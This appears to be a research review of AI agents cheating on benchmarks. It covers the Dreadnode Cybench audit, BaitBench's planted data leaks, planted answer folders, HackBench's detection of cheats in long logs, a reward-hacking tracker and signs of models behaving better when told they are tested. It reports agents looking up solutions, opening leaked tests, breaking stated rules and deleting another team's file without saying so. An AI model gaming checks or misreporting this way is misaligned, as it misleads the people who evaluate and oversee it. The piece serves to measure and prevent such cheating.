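Many public benchmarks leave such openings. For *Terminal Wrench* (2026), researchers told agents to look for ways to pass 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without solving them. After more than 40,000 trials, they confirmed that 331 of the tasks (18%) could be passed this way. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports a similar audit of 1,860 tasks from the same benchmarks and counts 409 (22%). In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten well-known agent benchmarks and found that most would give a near-perfect score to an agent that solved nothing. These audits show what an agent could do if it tried, but not how often agents do it unprompted.

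### Pass rate and solve rate

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, is the most thorough study of this problem in a single benchmark. The team ran 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions. To solve one, an agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The agents had web access, and people had published solutions to these puzzles years before. Each model tried each task once under each of three prompts, which gave 1,518 records, or traces. The team analysed 1,495 of them, leaving out the 23 from one model under one prompt because the model mostly did nothing.

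They report three rates, each as a share of all tasks:

- The pass rate counts every task on which the agent submitted the right flag.
- The solve rate counts only the passes without any sign of cheating.
- Cheat propensity counts the tasks on which the agent tried to cheat, whether or not it then passed.

With no instruction about cheating, the average pass rate was 41.5% and the average solve rate was 26.1%. Models cheated in 78 of the 210 passes, and 21 of the 22 models did so at least once. Nearly all of the cheating was searching the web for the solution. Models tried to cheat on 167 tasks and still failed 89 of them.

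Earlier audits found much less cheating on Cybench, in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Part of the difference is that Kouremetis and colleagues define cheating more broadly. They count failed attempts, as well as searches that name the competition even if the agent never opened a solution. They also ran a condition with no rule against cheating, whereas other evaluations may already tell agents not to cheat.

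The other two prompts forbade cheating. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the task legitimately and not to search for the answer. The severe prompt listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Cheat propensity fell from 33.0% with no prohibition to 18.6% under the standard prompt and 8.5% under the severe one. The table shows passes and solves out of 23 tasks for five models, and the totals for the 21 models with valid results under both prompts.

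| Model | No rule: passed | No rule: solved | Standard rule: passed | Standard rule: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 11 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| All 21 models, of 483 | 205 | 130 | 204 | 174 |

Kouremetis and colleagues say that cheating inflated scores by up to a factor of five, based on GPT-5.4, which passed ten tasks but solved only two without cheating. But a model that cheated on a task might still have been able to solve it. When told not to cheat, GPT-5.4 solved nine tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20, about as many as each had passed without that instruction. Across the 21 models, the pass rate was 42.4% without the instruction, and the solve rate was 36.0% with it. This gap of about six points is a better estimate of how much cheating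 exaggerated the models' ability than the 15-point gap between the pass and solve rates without the instruction.

The solve rate without a rule is therefore closer to a lower limit on ability than a measure of it. Even that limit is imperfect, since a model may have memorised some of these old puzzles in training, and its searches wouldn't show this. Results for single models are also noisy. The team estimates from the tasks where no model cheated that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks out of 23 by chance.

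Even under the severe prompt, eight models each passed at least one task by cheating. The number of tasks on which agents searched the web for answers fell from 161 to 25, but the number on which they looked for the flag in the test machinery rose from 15 to 20. In seven cases the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

### What counts as cheating

If the prompt states no rule against searching for the solution, it is debatable whether doing so is cheating, since the agent was given a search tool and a goal. Either way, the score isn't a valid measure of hacking skill, so a designer has to discount the pass. The rates under prompts that do state a rule are the ones that show whether the agent breaks rules.

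*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) shows how much the wording can matter. In an earlier test, OpenAI's Astra was told that it was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess" and had access to a chess engine. When Hoang repeated the test, Astra used the engine in all 20 games without saying so at the end. Hoang then added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model can work out through its own thinking. Astra read the file and didn't use the engine in any of five games. Five games is a small sample, but the change is much too large to be chance.

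*BenchShield* (2026) notes that benchmarks also differ on whether cheating includes failed attempts, minor breaches of the rules, and runs in which an agent starts to cheat but then stops and solves the task properly. Readers may need to check which of these cases two published cheating rates include before comparing them.

### Planting a shortcut in the data

Reading traces is slow and depends on judgement. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposes planting a known shortcut in the test, so that software can detect with certainty whether an agent took it. The agent must be free to ignore the shortcut and do the task properly.

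*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) plants a shortcut in the data. An agent gets a training table and a public test table and writes a program that predicts one column from 50 others. The agent can check the program's score on the public test as often as it likes. The researchers also score the program on a hidden table with the shortcut removed.

In one of the three tasks, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the target is

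y = βᵀx + bₑ + noise

Here βᵀx is a weighted sum of the 50 columns, which a program can learn, and bₑ is a random offset for entity e, unrelated to the columns. The same entities appear in the training and public test tables, so a program can estimate an entity's offset by averaging its training targets. This doesn't help on the hidden table, which has new entities. In another task, the public test contains near-copies of training rows. In the last task, the labels are coin flips, so no program can beat 50% except by chance, and the honest result is to report that there is nothing to find.

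The team ran each of seven agents on 180 versions of these tasks, and two judge models classified the submitted program as reward hacking in 57.1% of runs on average. The rate was 82.5% for the repeated entities, 72.5% for the near-copies and 16.3% for the coin flips, so the overall figure depends a good deal on the mix of tasks. In the two tasks with numeric answers, the programs classified as hacks had a median gap of 1.005 between their hidden and public errors, compared with 0.012 for the others.

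A prompt that warned against leaks, duplicates and overlapping entities lowered the hacking rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Much of that drop came from GPT-5.4, which fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked slightly more often with the warning. Asking the agent to assess each experiment's validity when logging it made almost no difference (55.6% without, 56.3% with). In a pilot on another benchmark, asking the agent only to log its experiments was followed by a drop in cheating from two of three runs to none of three, but such small samples are weak evidence that logging helped.

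"Reward hacking" is a loose label for some of these runs, because the judges' instructions included programs that contain no deliberate exploit but whose scores still collapse on the hidden table. A standard prediction method can pick up near-copies by itself, so some agents may have done ordinary work and built a model that learned a shortcut, much like the networks that recognised hospitals. Using an entity's past average is good practice if the same customers or devices will appear again. But the agents often knew what they were using. In runs that both judges called hacks, six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned the method at least 88% of the time. Agents that named the shortcut didn't necessarily think it was wrong. DeepSeek described it as a successful strategy in 77.9% of these runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%.

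### Planting the answers on the machine

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) made the shortcut more obvious. For each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, it planted a folder called "admin" on the agent's machine, containing the official solution and the hidden tests, as if someone had leaked them by accident. File monitors record every time the agent opens or changes one of these files. Five agents each attempted all the tasks under five prompts. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent opened a planted file.

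| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended ways" | "There may be a leak" | "Don't open solutions or tests" | "Don't read this folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

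(The column headings paraphrase the prompts.)

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning in the second column the most realistic, because a designer who knew the exact leak would fix it. That warning roughly halved the cheating rate for four models. Gemini's rate rose, but the increase could be due to chance. Agents also cheated more on harder tasks, but half of those that cheated under this warning first did so in the first quarter of the run, so they were evidently not waiting until they were stuck.

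Specific rules worked much better here than on BaitBench. A rule against opening a file is easier to obey than one against relying on leaked information, because recognising a leak takes some analysis. BaitBench also used mostly older models. A general warning had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro in either evaluation.

The monitors accurately record whether an agent opened a file, but not what it did next. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. A client would probably see that very differently from silent copying, but the benchmark counts both the same way. The "no warning" column is also ambiguous in the same way as Dreadnode's first condition. Roth and colleagues say that a notice in the folder indicates that agents shouldn't explore it, but the published notice only explains what the files are for.

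### Agents that ignore the answer

A few months earlier, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) had drawn almost the opposite lesson from nearly the same experiment in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*. They planted complete solutions in three benchmarks and measured how often an agent found the solution and how often it then opened, ran or otherwise used it. The ranges cover three models.

| Benchmark | Saw the solution | Interacted with it |
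|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps) | over 90% | under 7% |

In AppWorld, one command "returns the complete solution to this task", according to the help text. The open model gpt-oss-120b saw this text in 97.5% of its attempts and used the command in 0.5%. Engländer and colleagues consider this a defect and call it a lack of environmental curiosity. An agent that overlooks a finished solution will probably overlook other useful surprises too.

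The agents might instead have left the solution alone because they recognised it as off limits. The counts alone can't rule that out, but several results suggest that the agents took too little notice of it. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solutions it had seen 18% of the time with little reasoning and 46% of the time with a lot. Removing a file-editing tool has no bearing on honesty, yet it roughly doubled the use of planted solutions. The prompt that made agents investigate most also gave the best scores on the original Terminal-Bench, which has no planted solutions.

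So a low cheating rate can mean that the agent never saw the shortcut, saw it without understanding it, or understood it and declined to use it. Only the last is a reason to trust the agent, and the other two may not prevent cheating by a more capable model. The warnings had a large effect in Roth and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that those newer models often understood the shortcut and chose whether to take it. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it would avoid leaked labels. A designer who plants a shortcut should record each time it appears on the agent's screen and each time the agent opens it, and report the second count as a share of the first.

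### Finding cheating in long logs

Most cheating uses shortcuts that nobody planted, and the only way to find it is to read what the agent did. This seems manageable on short programming tasks. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a model judge was very good at spotting clear cases, and that extra hidden tests caught few more.

Cheating is harder to find in long runs. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, a benchmark from Meta's researchers in which a model must find the exact commands a research agent used to cheat. According to *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026), it has 169 logs with a median length of over a million characters. A log has about 264 commands, and typically only one of them is a cheat. The agent cheated by itself in 41 logs, and the researchers inserted the cheating into the other 128 and adjusted the later output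 to fit.

Claude Opus 5 did best, with an F1 of 64.88 out of 100, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder with 61.47. No other model reached 53. For a log with one cheating command, a model that names two commands, one of them correct, gets an F1 of 67. The best score is therefore good enough to help a human reviewer, who would have a handful of commands to check instead of hundreds, but too low for automatic decisions. Every log in the set contains cheating, so the scores also don't measure how often a model would wrongly flag an honest agent, and such errors would lower a solve rate.

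Kouremetis and colleagues noticed that their judge missed things in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added a simple program that searches every trace for suspicious patterns, such as the name of a competition in a web search. The judge checked the trace again wherever its result differed from the program's, and a person settled the remaining cases. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested models on 517 coding traces and found that they detect cheating better when given several runs to compare than when given only one. Benchmarks usually include several runs of each task, so this comparison takes little extra work.

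### Do the newest models cheat less?

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a reward hacking test of 20 models. The test has 25 private scenarios, and the score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

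| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large to be noise. Differences among the models with the lowest rates are less certain, because a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. The table also compares developers more than generations, although Google's two models suggest that a developer's rate can vary widely between models.

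It is much less clear whether such results carry over to flaws that nobody planted. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other tests of cheating, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 cheated the most of the four on the planted files but the least on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and only a cheat can pass. This is only weak evidence against a single tendency to cheat, because four models are too few for a firm conclusion and neither test had much room to rank them. All four cheated on 78% to 100% of ImpossibleBench's tasks and on at most 2% of EvilGenie's.

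A better experiment would use the flawed tasks that *Terminal Wrench* catalogued. A designer could run a dozen or more models on those tasks without mentioning shortcuts, run the same models on similar tasks with planted shortcuts, and check whether the models that exploit the original flaws more often also take the planted shortcuts more often.

One small piece of evidence suggests that an agent's behavior on planted shortcuts may not predict its behavior on accidental ones. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the runs on most of the planted scenarios in an unfinished benchmark. On a public task with an accidental flaw, however, it tailored its solution to the test data and did work outside the part the checker timed. This was a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

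### Could the agent know it is a test?

The same post reports an experiment on one planted scenario in which Fable 5.2 did cheat. With the original prompt, it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% and 53%).

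The obvious reading is that Fable 5.2 behaves better when it believes someone is watching. If so, it will also behave better whenever it works out for itself that a scenario is artificial, and a planted answer file is a fairly strong clue. Alternatively, it may have behaved better because the line saying that the test measures behaviour also made clear that how it gets the result matters, which the original prompt may not have done. Both explanations also fit Astra's change at chess after Hoang's definition. peralice has since become less sure of the original interpretation and changed the post's title.

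Telling an agent that it is being tested may reduce cheating because the agent responds to being tested, or because the remark clarifies the task. A designer could separate these explanations by writing four versions of the prompt, with and without an explicit rule against the shortcut, and with and without the remark. If the remark still lowers cheating when the rule is explicit, the agent is responding to being tested. If the remark makes no difference once the rule is there, it had probably just clarified the task.

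This question affects how to read the Gray Swan table, where Fable 5.2 has one of the lowest rates, at 4.1%. peralice's result is a reason to apply that rate only to scenarios like Gray Swan's, though it doesn't show that the model was faking good behavior. A company should check the logs of its own work before assuming the same rate there.

### What a designer can do

For an ordinary benchmark of ability, the designer mostly wants cheating to be impossible or visible, whatever the agent's motives. These steps help:

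1. Keep the answers and the grading code off the agent's machine, and grade the result somewhere else after the agent has stopped. Where the task doesn't need the internet, turn it off. Leaks can be subtle. When Li and colleagues had an AI agent draft a benchmark about replies to peer reviewers, its supposedly neutral evidence files contained notes that gave away the verdicts.
2. Before release, tell a few strong agents to pass without solving the tasks, as the *Terminal Wrench* team did, and fix whatever they find.
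3. State in the prompt what the agent may not do, as specifically as possible. This costs nothing, and in the Dreadnode audit it didn't lower the solve rate.
4. Check the outcome by a second route that doesn't share the first one's weakness. BaitBench's hidden tables work because the shortcut is absent from them. More hidden tests of the same kind, as in EvilGenie, add little.
5. Read the traces, with a model judge, a pattern search and a person for the disputed cases. Include some runs that passed without raising any suspicion, since these show what the other checks miss.
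6. Publish the pass rate and the solve rate together, with the share of runs in which the agent tried to cheat and the definition used. If the gap is large, close the route and run the affected tasks again, because neither rate says whether the agent could have solved them.

Kouremetis and colleagues looked for this kind of reporting in the documents that seven developers publish about their models. Four evaluate hacking ability, but none of the four reported checking those results for cheating. Anthropic did exclude cheated runs from Claude Opus 4.7's software engineering scores, so the practice is feasible.
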